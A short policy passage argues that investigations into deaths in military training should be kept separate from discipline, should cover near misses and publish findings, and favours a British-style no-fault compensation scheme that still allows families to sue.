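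After a death, the people who investigate the cause should be separate from those who decide on punishment. International aviation rules make prevention the sole purpose of accident investigations, and the US military keeps its safety investigations apart from disciplinary ones. An engineer is more likely to admit having seen a gap in the data if the admission won't be used to dismiss him. But confidential evidence can leave the family with an incomplete explanation, so investigators should publish their findings and reasons even if they protect individual statements. They should also examine near misses, because the experiments on blame suggest that people judge a bad decision more harshly when somebody dies. If two trainees had collapsed and recovered the year before, an investigation could have found the missing data then.

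Compensation shouldn't have to wait until fault is decided. A no-fault scheme pays when a mission kills someone, whoever made the mistake. If 10,000 people a year took dangerous courses and two died, paying each family $1 million would cost $200 per trainee. Britain has had a no-fault scheme for its forces since 2005 and still lets them sue for negligence. In the United States, death benefits are a reason to keep families out of court. The British approach seems better, because a family that has already received enough to live on can sue to find out what happened and needn't settle early for the money.
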